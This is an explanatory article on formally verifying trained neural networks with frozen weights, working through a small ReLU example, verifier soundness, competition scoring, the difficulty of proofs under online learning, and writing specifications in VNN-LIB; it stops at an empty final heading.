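# Formal verification of trained neural networks with fixed weights

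## What a frozen network is and what a proof about it says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as required on every input it may receive. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. Researchers have since tried to apply this kind of proof to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic procedure fitted to data. Once those numbers stop changing, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so a claim about all its outputs on a given set of inputs is a mathematical claim that somebody can try to prove or refute.

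### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. A neuron, its basic unit, multiplies each input by a constant called a weight, adds the products and another constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Albarghouthi's first example computes max(0, 2x + 1) from a single input x. An input of 3 gives 7, while an input of −2 gives −3 before the activation and 0 after it.

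Without the ReLU or some other nonlinear step, the network would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Each ReLU can put a kink in the function, and with enough kinks a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a layer as z′ = σ(Wz + b), where z is the layer's input, W the weights, b the biases and σ the activation function. The network is the composition of its layers. Computing the network's output for a given input is called inference.

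Training produces the weights. In its most common form, developers collect inputs together with the desired outputs, a cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, distinguishes offline learning, in which developers freeze the model at the end of development, from online learning, in which the system keeps updating its parameters from data it receives in operation. Under online learning, a proof about the system's weights may no longer apply after an update, because the system may then compute a different function.

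A frozen network is the product of offline training. It still gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule that maps inputs to outputs does not change. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the variable input and θ is a list of constant real numbers. Here f is the ideal function, computed in exact arithmetic, and a computer that rounds its numbers computes a slightly different function.

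### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill a square. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

a = x1 + x2

b = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

All its weights are 1 or −1 and all its biases are 0. Inference takes a few seconds of mental arithmetic.

| x1 | x2 | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
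| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The largest value of y on the square is 2. The table does not prove this, since it covers only five of the infinitely many inputs.

### The question

Full correctness cannot be proved for most networks, because the proof would need a definition of the correct output. Turing could prove that his routine computed the factorial because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial, but nobody has a definition of "picture of a cat". As Albarghouthi points out, people use neural networks precisely where they cannot write such a definition down. One can still prove particular properties that a network ought to have.

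Liu and colleagues give the general form. Choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and ask whether

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For the example network, let X be the whole square. Two properties will do:

- Property A: y is at most 2.5 for every input in the square.
- Property B: y is at most 1.5 for every input in the square.

Property A is true and property B is false. Exact verification of a ReLU network often takes this form. For example, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a network's single output stays at or below a threshold for every point of a box. Wong's lecture notes *Verification* (2022) recast the question as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin of safety anywhere in X and checking whether it is negative. The margin is 2.5 − y for A, with a minimum of 0.5,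 and 1.5 − y for B, with a minimum of −0.5.

The input (1, 0) refutes B, because it lies in the square and gives y = 2, which is more than 1.5. An input that violates a property is called a counterexample, and anyone who can run the network can check it. Testing inputs and finding y below 2.5 cannot prove A, however many are tested, because A also covers all the others.

### Why testing does not settle it

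People usually gain confidence in a network by testing it on many inputs, which works quite well for finding faults. In the example network, y exceeds 1.5 on 9/64 of the square, or about 14 percent, so random sampling will probably refute B before long, though ten draws would all miss that region with a probability of about 22 percent. A has no counterexamples, so testing can only produce a long run of passed tests, which doesn't prove that A holds for every input.

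Testing a network on a grid of inputs is more systematic, but it leaves the inputs between grid points untested, however fast the computer is. For a network with five inputs, trying 100 values of each gives 100^5 = 10^10 points, which takes under three hours at a million evaluations per second. For a small greyscale image of 784 pixels, the same method gives 10^1568 points, which is too many to evaluate.

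It is easy to see how a fault could sit there. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons, which computes

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.002) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.005) + ReLU(x − 0.008)].

This function is zero up to x = 0.002, rises to 3 at x = 0.005, falls back to zero at x = 0.008 and stays there. A grid of 100 evenly spaced values has its first two points at 0 and about 0.0101, so all 100 tests return exactly 0 even though the network is off by 3 at x = 0.005. A finer grid would catch this spike but could still miss a narrower one. Ruling out all such spikes requires a limit on how fast the output can change, and that limit has to be proved from the weights.

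Engineers compressed the large table of advisories for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, into neural networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons each. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they judge this insufficient to show that the continuous networks have no faults. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million single points would amount to about 17 values per input. Each encounter passes through many points as the aircraft move, so the simulations covered the inputs more densely than that, but they still tested only a finite set of points. A proof would also guarantee that there are no irregularities "hiding between the discrete points", as the paper puts it.

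A finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs by dividing them into a finite number of cases. Katz and colleagues give a small network with two hidden ReLU neurons whose output always equals its input. One way to build it is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −(−x), which is x. These two cases cover every real number, so the proof doesn't require testing a grid of inputs.

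### Three answers, and how far to trust them

Real networks have too many cases for a person to work through, so the work falls to a verifier, a program that takes the network, X and Y and tries to settle the property. It can end in three ways: with a proof, with a counterexample, or undecided. The last often just means that time ran out. Katz and colleagues met all three outcomes on ACAS Xu. For a property about distant and much slower intruders, their verifier found proofs for 41 networks and timed out on the remaining 4. For a different property it produced an input on which one network's advice contradicted the original table. (Their paper, like many others, phrases the query in reverse. The verifier looks for a violating input, so "SAT", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and "UNSAT" means that the property holds.)

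A reader can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to rely on the verifier for a bare claim of "proved". Verifiers are therefore judged by two standard criteria. A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property.

A sound verifier will never return "proved" for property B. It may find the counterexample (1, 0), or it may give up. A verifier that is both sound and complete will eventually prove A and refute B. Even a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. Useful incomplete verifiers can prove some properties by using approximations that contain every true output and possibly more. *FAME* (2026) describes how such a verifier can answer "don't know" for a true property. Suppose that a quick method establishes only that y is at most 4 on the square. This bound is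 correct but doesn't prove A, because it doesn't exclude outputs between 2.5 and 4.

Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly from paper to paper. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" if it finds none is therefore complete, though unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses stricter definitions, under which a sound verifier must give only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one must produce one or the other in finite time. Liu and colleagues use the terms more loosely, so an incomplete solver can report "violated" merely because its approximation extends outside Y. Such a report includes no counterexample, and the property may still be true.

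The field's annual contest penalises wrong answers heavily. Under the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for an undecided result and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94 percent of the time. The organisers usually do not know the true answer, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input that the organisers can run.

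That rule works when somebody can find the counterexample. If nobody can, a false "proved" may go unnoticed. For example, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of problems in the 2023 competition for which no participant found any counterexample, while the team behind one verifier, Marabou, reported proofs for all of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou called.

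To create problems with known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a slim margin while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They discarded every planted fault that a strong automated search could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that claims a proof on one of these problems is wrong, and the test exposed bugs in the well-known tools Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which later won the 2026 competition. Because these networks were built to contain hidden faults, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary networks contain them, but they show that a strong search can miss a counterexample. The bugs also show that "sound" describes a verifier's method on paper, which its code may not implement correctly.

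### What lies outside the proof

Even a flawless proof covers only the inputs in X and the requirement Y. Property A applies only to the square, so it remains true even though the input (2, 0), which is outside X, gives y = 4, above 2.5. If the surrounding system can feed the network such an input, the proof does not cover the result. A proof also does not show that Y was the right requirement. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder was distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found genuine counterexamples in 35 networks, but the requirement proved too strict. The behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advice. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification, deciding what to require of the network, is harder than verification.

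## Why fixed weights make a static proof possible

Property A, the claim that the example network's output never exceeds 2.5 on the square, can be proved in a few lines. The proof relies on constant weights, and following it shows why it fails if the weights can change.

### Finitely many linear pieces

The two hidden neurons receive a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Each of these numbers is either negative or not, so there are four cases, and in each of them the ReLUs drop out of the formula for y:

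| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| zero or positive | zero or positive | 2·x1 |
| zero or positive | negative | x1 + x2 |
| negative | zero or positive | x1 − x2 |
| negative | negative | 0 |

On the square, each case covers a triangle whose corners are the centre and two neighbouring corners of the square. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so we only need to evaluate y at the centre and the four corners of the square. The output is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other three points. The maximum over the square is therefore 2, and property A holds.

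The same argument works for larger networks. When the weights are constants, every neuron's input is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, plus a bias. Once we know which ReLUs pass their input through and which return zero, the network reduces to one linear function on a region with flat sides. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n of these on-off patterns, so it is a piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the worst output on each piece. An algorithm can therefore settle any property over a box of inputs, provided that linear inequalities also describe the acceptable outputs. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a tool that translates readable specifications into queries for the verifier Marabou. The tool rejects nonlinear specifications because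 Marabou accepts only linear constraints.

The number of activation patterns is finite but can be enormous. The 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, so a practical verifier can't check them one by one.

The simple argument above needs a fixed number of inputs and piecewise-linear neurons as well as fixed weights. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, a type of network that reads sequences. They show that no algorithm can determine in general whether any input makes an encoder give a chosen output, if the encoder is modeled as theorists usually model it. An algorithm can answer this question when the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, as real computers do, but the problem remains very hard in some of the cases they consider.

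### When the weights become unknowns

If the weights can change, a guarantee has to hold for every weight setting that the system's data stream could produce. The weights become unknowns, which the network multiplies by the inputs and by each other. In the example network, the first hidden neuron contributes v × (w1·x1 + w2·x2) to the output whenever it is active, where w1 and w2 are its input weights and v is its output weight. This is linear in x1 and x2 when the weights are constant, but when they vary it contains products of three unknowns, such as v·w1·x1. Each further layer adds another factor, so with ten layers of weights some terms multiply ten weights and an input.

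A solver can avoid these high powers by giving each neuron's output its own variable, but it still has to handle products of variables. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) encode ReLU networks this way in *Abstract Gradient Training* and note that the layer constraints become quadratic, because both the weights and the activations they multiply are now variables. If the analysis also covers training, it needs a separate set of weight variables for every training step.

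A similar difficulty arises in control theory, where searching for a neural controller and its certificate at the same time is a nonconvex problem. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) therefore trains candidate controllers heuristically, then checks them with exact acceptance tests for fixed controllers. The guarantee comes from these tests, so it does not depend on how the optimiser found the candidate.

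Complexity theory gives some idea of how much harder the question becomes when the weights are not fixed. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) prove that deciding whether any choice of weights brings a network's total error on given data below a threshold is ∃ℝ-complete. This means it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends the result to fully connected two-layer networks. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete for such networks with only two inputs, two outputs and ReLU activations.

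These theorems concern training, so they don't directly measure how hard it is to verify an online learner. They also don't show that verification with variable weights is impossible, since Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for deciding polynomial systems over the reals in the first half of the twentieth century. (The compendium notes that with some other activation functions, the training problem might be undecidable.) The more basic obstacle is that nobody has specified which weights the data stream can produce. If it can produce any weights, most useful properties are false, because some setting of the weights violates them.

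The example network shows how little it takes. Suppose that one update moves the first output weight from 1 to 1.3, so that the network now computes

y = 1.3 × ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

At (1, 1) the output is 1.3 × 2 + 0 = 2.6, so property A is false. The old proof is still correct for the function the network computed with its old weights, but the new weights define a different function.

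If only the first output weight v changes, the maximum of y on the square is the larger of 2v and 2, so property A holds up to v = 1.25 and fails beyond it. If all six weights can change by up to t in either direction, the maximum can reach (1 + t)(2 + 4t), so the property is guaranteed only up to about t = 0.079. Expanding this product gives a t² term because weights in one layer multiply weights in the other, so small changes in both layers compound.

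### Determinism and history

A frozen network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. An online learner with a fixed random seed and a fixed data stream is deterministic too, so determinism doesn't fully explain why a frozen network is verifiable, although it is a common explanation.

Suppose the example network keeps training its two output weights while it is in use. After each training example, it adds 0.075 × (target − y) × (the output of that weight's hidden neuron) to each weight, which is one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose the first example is the input (1, 1) with target 4. The network outputs 2 and the hidden neurons output 2 and 0, so the first output weight rises by 0.075 × 2 × 2 = 0.3, to 1.3, and the second doesn't change. This is the update that broke property A. If the target had been 2, the error would have been zero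 and neither weight would have changed.

Both runs are repeatable, but y is at most 2.5 on the whole square after only one of the two streams. The learner's output is a deterministic function of the current input and all the examples it has learned from so far, a list that grows with each new example. Once the weights are frozen, the output depends only on the current input, so a proof has to cover just the possible inputs, which form a square for the example network.

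A frozen network doesn't have to be deterministic either. Suppose a program uses the example network to raise an alert at random, with probability y/4. Nobody can predict an individual alert, but the function from inputs to probabilities is fixed, and property A implies that the probability of an alert never exceeds 0.625 on the square. This guarantee applies to the output distribution, not to a single draw. Proving that some output never occurs would require showing that its probability is exactly zero. The softmax function, which language models commonly use to turn scores into probabilities, gives every option a positive probability, so such a proof needs a sampling rule that discards some options.

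### Frozen weights with a memory

Freezing the weights removes dependence on history only if the system has no other memory. A recurrent network does have other memory, because it passes an internal state from each step to the next. Take a single neuron that starts at h = 0, receives an input x between −1 and 1 at each step and replaces h with ReLU(h + x). Its weights never change, but after three inputs of 1, h is 3, so the claim "h is at most 2.5" is true for the first two steps and false at the third.

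A proof can sometimes still cover every possible history. If the neuron instead computes ReLU(0.5h + x), then h never exceeds 2, since a state of at most 2 leads to a next state of at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The method is to find a set of states and check that one step from any of them stays inside the set. It works here because halving the old state makes the effect of past inputs fade.

A language model's memory is its context, the text it receives before producing the next piece of output. For a frozen model, this text is the input, so the fixed-weights argument still applies in principle. In practice, the input set X becomes enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read), there are about 10^4,699 contexts of 1,000 tokens. A proof about one short prompt template with a single free slot covers only prompts that fit that template.

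A model can also pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights that keep learning from feedback in deployment, and compares base agents with ones that also have instructions or a store. On one task, Mistral Large scored 0 in all four recorded results in its base form and 1 in three of the four with a store. On another, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1 once in its base form and never with its store. Four results per task are too few to attribute either difference to the store. Even so, the store can affect the output, so a proof must cover every store that deployment could produce. Frozen weights therefore give less assurance about such an agent than about a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs.

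### Proofs about parameters that keep changing

The best objection to the fixed-weights argument comes from adaptive control, where engineers have long proved the stability of systems whose parameters change all the time. A textbook case shows how this is possible. Suppose that a quantity x should stay near zero but changes at the rate θx + u, where θ is an unknown constant and u is the controller's action. The controller keeps an estimate p of θ, applies u = −kx − px for some positive k, and changes p at the rate gx², where g is a positive constant. Now consider

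V = x²/2 + (p − θ)²/(2g).

Differentiating V with respect to time cancels the unknown θ and leaves −kx², so V never increases and x can't grow beyond a limit set by the starting value of V. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function. The proof holds whatever path p takes, because the update rule is part of the system under study.

Researchers have extended this approach to deep networks. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) updates a network's weights in real time and proves that, with a probability given by a theorem, the error in following a desired path eventually stays within a bound. The proof relies on an approximation result that requires the network's inputs to always stay inside a bounded region. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) includes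 a projection in its update law, the usual way to keep estimated weights within set limits. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) reverses the usual argument: fixed-weight networks that run without feedback lack formal guarantees of stability, which real-time adaptation can provide.

This is a fair criticism of a network that somebody trains offline and then installs in a machine without further analysis. It doesn't apply to all fixed weights, since *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* gives tests that can certify a fixed controller together with the system it steers. An adaptive-control theorem bounds the physical system's tracking error over time, but it doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies something like property A at every moment. The designers also choose the update law to make the proof possible. A learner that trains on whatever data arrives, using a standard optimiser, has no such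 theorem.

Another way to allow changing weights is to choose a design in which every permitted setting has the property. For example, replacing the output y with min(y, 2.5) preserves property A through all updates, because the result can never exceed 2.5. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a more interesting property of this kind, that a particular type of layer stays monotone at every training step under any optimiser, loss or dataset. This is stronger than checking a network after training, which certifies one setting of the weights at a time. But it covers only the property that the design guarantees, so capping y doesn't make the output correct.

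### Bounding the weights that training can reach

Sosnin and colleagues use abstract gradient training to analyse the training process itself. They start from the initial weights and a description of how the training data might differ from the original, for example by having a certain number of examples removed or relabelled. At each training step, they compute a range containing every gradient the permitted data could produce, and from it a range containing every possible new value of each weight. After the last step, they can check a property for all weights in the final ranges at once.

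The online version of the example network is small enough for the same calculation. Suppose it trains on the input (1, 1) with an unknown target between 2 and 3.5. After one update, the first output weight lies between 1 and 1.225. This is below the limit of 1.25, so property A holds for every permitted target. After a second update of the same kind, the weight can reach 1.3825, which is above the limit, so property A is no longer guaranteed.

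Simple interval arithmetic overestimates the range of weights that training can reach. The new weight is v + 0.15 × (target − 2v), and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of v as if they could have different values. After the second update, it gives a range of 0.9325 to 1.45, while the true range is 1 to 1.3825. Both ranges are sound, since each contains every reachable weight. But the excess carries over into the next step, and training usually takes many steps.

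Sosnin and colleagues measured this excess on a ten-parameter classifier trained on 128 points, considering the effect of flipping one label. Interval bounds took 2.2 seconds to compute and gave parameter ranges whose widths totalled 339.7. An exact optimisation over the whole training run took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3, about 22 times tighter. They then tried every possible flip and confirmed that each end of the exact ranges is reached by some flip.

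The interval version scales further. It typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and for a model of household electricity use it gave meaningful error bounds even when an adversary could slightly alter the entire dataset. In another experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network that classifies retinal scans. Its certified accuracy stayed above that of the original model until at least 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 could be wrong. Wider and deeper networks generally got weaker guarantees. All these results assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and training settings such as the learning rate stay fixed. A deployed learner that faces an open-ended stream of data has no fixed data order and no final training step.

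Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, work in the opposite direction. They first compute a region of weights in which the model is certified to meet a requirement. Any training method can then propose an update, and they move the new weights back into the region if they fall outside it. For property A and the first output weight, the region would be all values up to 1.25, so a proposed 1.3 would become 1.25. The method needs no assumptions about the new data, because the model meets the requirement anywhere in the region. It is therefore the most direct answer to the claim that learning and proof are incompatible.

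The method's requirement in their experiments is average accuracy on an earlier task, so it does not cover every input in a set. The bounds also loosen as networks get deeper, and they acknowledge that this can leave the early layers of a deep network effectively frozen, with room for change only near the output. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they trained the whole network on the first task and only the final layer afterwards, so the guarantee depended partly on keeping most of the network fixed.

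Two papers look for other compromises. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the loss of certification as the main obstacle to continual learning in deployment, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one specific released file. It proposes language models that learn while this file stays the same, and offers a proof that training can't move the weights outside a certain set. The proof is one of eight linked steps in the paper's argument. Six others rest on measurements, and the remaining one is still open. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) instead performs the check at the time of use, and gives a deterministic guarantee for each call to a network that contains learned updates. This check can catch a bad update in operation, but a regulator can't use it to determine beforehand what the system will do on every input.

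### Guarantees on average

Many guarantees for learners are statistical, and it is easy to mistake them for proofs of the kind that property A has. Property A is an absolute claim, because it covers every input in X. A statistical claim typically reads

with probability at least 1 − β, the average loss on new data is at most δ.

The average here is taken over a distribution of inputs, and the probability reflects the chance involved in drawing a finite sample from it. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a certified error rate must exceed the measured rate by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of test examples. With 1,000 examples and 99 percent confidence (β = 0.01), the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a measured worst-case error of 5 percent supports a certified figure of 9.8 percent. Even a certified average error of 1 percent permits failure on one input in a hundred,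 and these may be the inputs that matter. The guarantee also no longer holds if the inputs in use come from a different distribution.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses abstract gradient training to bound the expected gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The bounds are sound with high probability, and in experiments up to the scale of training a classifier on top of a language model, they are far tighter than earlier sound bounds. They can still become vacuous as depth or training time grows, and a bound may improve because the analysis is tighter, even if the model is no better.

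Theorists often prove regret bounds for online learners. Regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single setting of the weights, chosen with hindsight. Under suitable assumptions, usually including a convex loss, it grows no faster than a constant times √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This can hold even when an adversary picks the data. But if the bound is exactly √T and each mistake adds 1 to the loss, the learner may make 100 more mistakes than the best fixed choice over 10,000 rounds, and the bound doesn't limit when they happen. If the best fixed choice is itself unsafe, low regret doesn't show that the learner is safe. A regret bound may be enough for a film recommender, but a requirement that something must never happen needs an absolute guarantee.

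### What has to stay fixed

The proof of property A covers a function from numbers to numbers. It applies to a product only if everything that determines this function, and everything that connects its inputs and outputs to the world, stays the same.

The function to be verified depends on the network's weights, biases and architecture (the layers, their connections and the activation functions), and also on some constants that are easier to overlook. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages collected during training. If a developer leaves the program in training mode, these averages keep changing during use even though no optimiser is running, and the function changes with them.

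Preprocessing needs the same care. Daggitt and colleagues verify a small neural controller that keeps a simulated car on a road in a crosswind. Sensor readings from −4 to 4 metres become numbers from 0 to 1 before they reach the network, so "within 3.25 metres of the centre" becomes "between 0.09375 and 0.90625" in the verifier's query. Suppose an engineer later changes the assumed sensor range to ±5 metres without changing the network. A car 3.25 metres from the centre now produces the input 0.825, which under the verified scaling meant 2.6 metres. The theorem about the network is still true, but it no longer supports the claim that the car stays on the road. To avoid this mismatch, their tool includes the scaling in the specification, which people write in metres.

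The decoding rule, which turns the network's numbers into an action, also belongs on the list. The same scores lead to opposite advice if the rule picks the lowest instead of the highest. For a system that samples its output, the rule includes the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and any cut-off that removes unlikely options. A language-model system also has standing instructions and perhaps a store of documents, which either stay fixed or become part of X.

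Some of this bookkeeping can be automated. The tool from Daggitt and colleagues saves a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, for every network and dataset that a result depends on. If someone retrains the network after verification, the hash no longer matches, and the larger proof that relied on the original network should fail.

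## Writing the property to be proved

Before verifying a network, somebody has to turn the requirement into a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The best way to do this depends mostly on what people already know about the right answer.

### Kinds of property

Properties A and B require the output to stay within a range for every input in a region. Such properties are useful when people can identify unacceptable outputs without knowing the exact correct one. For example, every generator in a power grid has a maximum power level, and a network that proposes generator settings should not propose one above that limit, whatever the best setting is.

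Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. For an image classifier, stating this property takes only the correct label for one photograph, which people can usually supply. Suppose that a program raises an alarm when the example network's output exceeds 1.5. At the input (0.5, 0.25) the output is 1, so there is no alarm. If each coordinate can change by up to d, the output can reach 1 + 2d, so the decision is robust up to d = 0.25 and no further. Showing robustness around a different input requires a new proof.

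Monotonicity is useful when experts know the direction of an effect but not its size. Ladner and colleagues describe competition networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, where a larger input must produce a larger estimate. The example network is monotone in x1, because x1 has a positive weight in both hidden neurons and the output adds the two neurons together. It isn't monotone in x2, because when x1 is 0, the output is the absolute value of x2, which falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once.

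Developers who have compressed, rounded or retrained a network often want to prove that its outputs are still close to those of the original, which can be true even if both networks are wrong. If a retrained copy of the example network has a first output weight of 1.3 instead of 1, the outputs differ by 0.3 × ReLU(x1 + x2), which is at most 0.6 on the square.

Agreement with a reference function comes closer to correctness, if people trust the reference. Even a crude reference can be useful. The example network's output equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so on the square it always lies within 0.5 of x1 + 0.5. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN uses the same kind of property. Its designers used a set of linear models to approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the property requires the network to stay within a margin of the model for each region. In 2026 the property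 held in 59 of 60 cases.

### Estimating the life of an aircraft part

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark that combines several of these kinds. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, such as a bearing, from a window of recent sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts as needed instead of on a fixed schedule. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs.

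As Ladner and colleagues describe them, the robustness properties take a randomly chosen test input, vary between 2 and 16 of its values by 5 to 40 percent, and limit how much the estimate may change. Because the output is a number, "the same answer" has to mean an answer within some tolerance. The monotonicity properties shift values by 5 to 20 percent in one direction. For instance, one might require that stronger vibration never lengthens the predicted life. The "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range if the inputs lie in certain ranges.

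In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 instances, each of which is one property of one network with a time limit. The property held in 45 instances and failed in 17. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and then searches near the most promising ones, also found all 17 counterexamples. The verifier CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples. A good search was therefore enough to find the faults in these networks, and verification added the 45 proofs.

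The percentages might make the robustness proofs seem broader than they are. If 16 of 400 values can vary, the other 384 stay exactly as recorded, so a fault that shifts every reading at once, such as a drop in supply voltage, lies outside X.

### The query a verifier receives

A verifier looks for a counterexample, so its input file lists the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. For property A, these are that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 and that y is greater than 2.5. In VNN-LIB, the field's standard format for properties, the query looks like this after an opening line with the version number:

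```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1, X[1] is x2 and Y[0] is y. No input satisfies all five assertions together, so the query is unsatisfiable and A is true. Changing 2.5 to 1.5 gives the query for B. The input (1, 0) satisfies all five of its assertions, so B is false.

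It is easy to write the requirement by mistake instead of its violation. If the last line were (<= Y[0] 2.5), the verifier could return (0, 0), and a reader could mistake this input for a counterexample even though it meets the requirement. A requirement with several parts is violated if any part is violated. For example, a classifier with ten classes violates local robustness if it outputs any of the nine wrong classes, so the query joins nine conditions with "or".

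Tools can also differ in what they accept. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, couldn't read strict inequalities such as the one in the last line. Replacing > with >= is safe for a proof because it only widens the search slightly. A successful proof then shows that y is always below 2.5, which implies A.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

The query above uses version 2.0 of the format, which appeared in 2026. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the previous version. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It couldn't specify the type of number the verifier should assume, and it didn't formally define what a query means.

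Benchmark designers worked around these limits by altering the networks. LinearizeNN's property relates the output to the input, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. To check monotonicity, people had to merge two copies of a network into one file. The verifier then analysed the merged network instead of the one to be deployed, and it couldn't reuse results from one copy when it analysed the other.

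Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of each query. Roy and her co-workers also wrote all three in Agda, a system for computer-checked proofs. A query can declare several networks, and each network can have several inputs and outputs. To check monotonicity in x1, a user declares the example network twice, marks the second copy as equal to the first, and looks for a pair of inputs with the same x2 where the second has a higher x1 but a lower output. Another marker is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

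The type "real" in the query is one of the new ones. It lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact even though the deployed program rounds its numbers. Roy and colleagues call this potentially unsound, but they prefer stating the assumption explicitly to leaving it unstated, as many verifiers do.

The new grammar also lets a query multiply variables, which allows nonlinear conditions such as a limit on the square of an output. The paper is inconsistent on whether version 1.0 already allowed this. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so the answer probably depended on the tool. The new grammar has no sines or cosines. A benchmark on power grids needs them for its physical constraints, so its designers built the constraints into extra layers of the network.

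Adoption of version 2.0 was quick but uneven. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they met something unfamiliar, so success on these benchmarks doesn't show that a tool can read 2.0. Four benchmarks in the second track, each with 50 instances, came only in version 2.0. Six of the 13 tools settled at least one of these 200 instances. α,β-CROWN settled all 200 and Vibecheck settled 187. They were the only tools to settle any instances of the benchmark for a network with several kinds of input. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

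### From metres to network inputs

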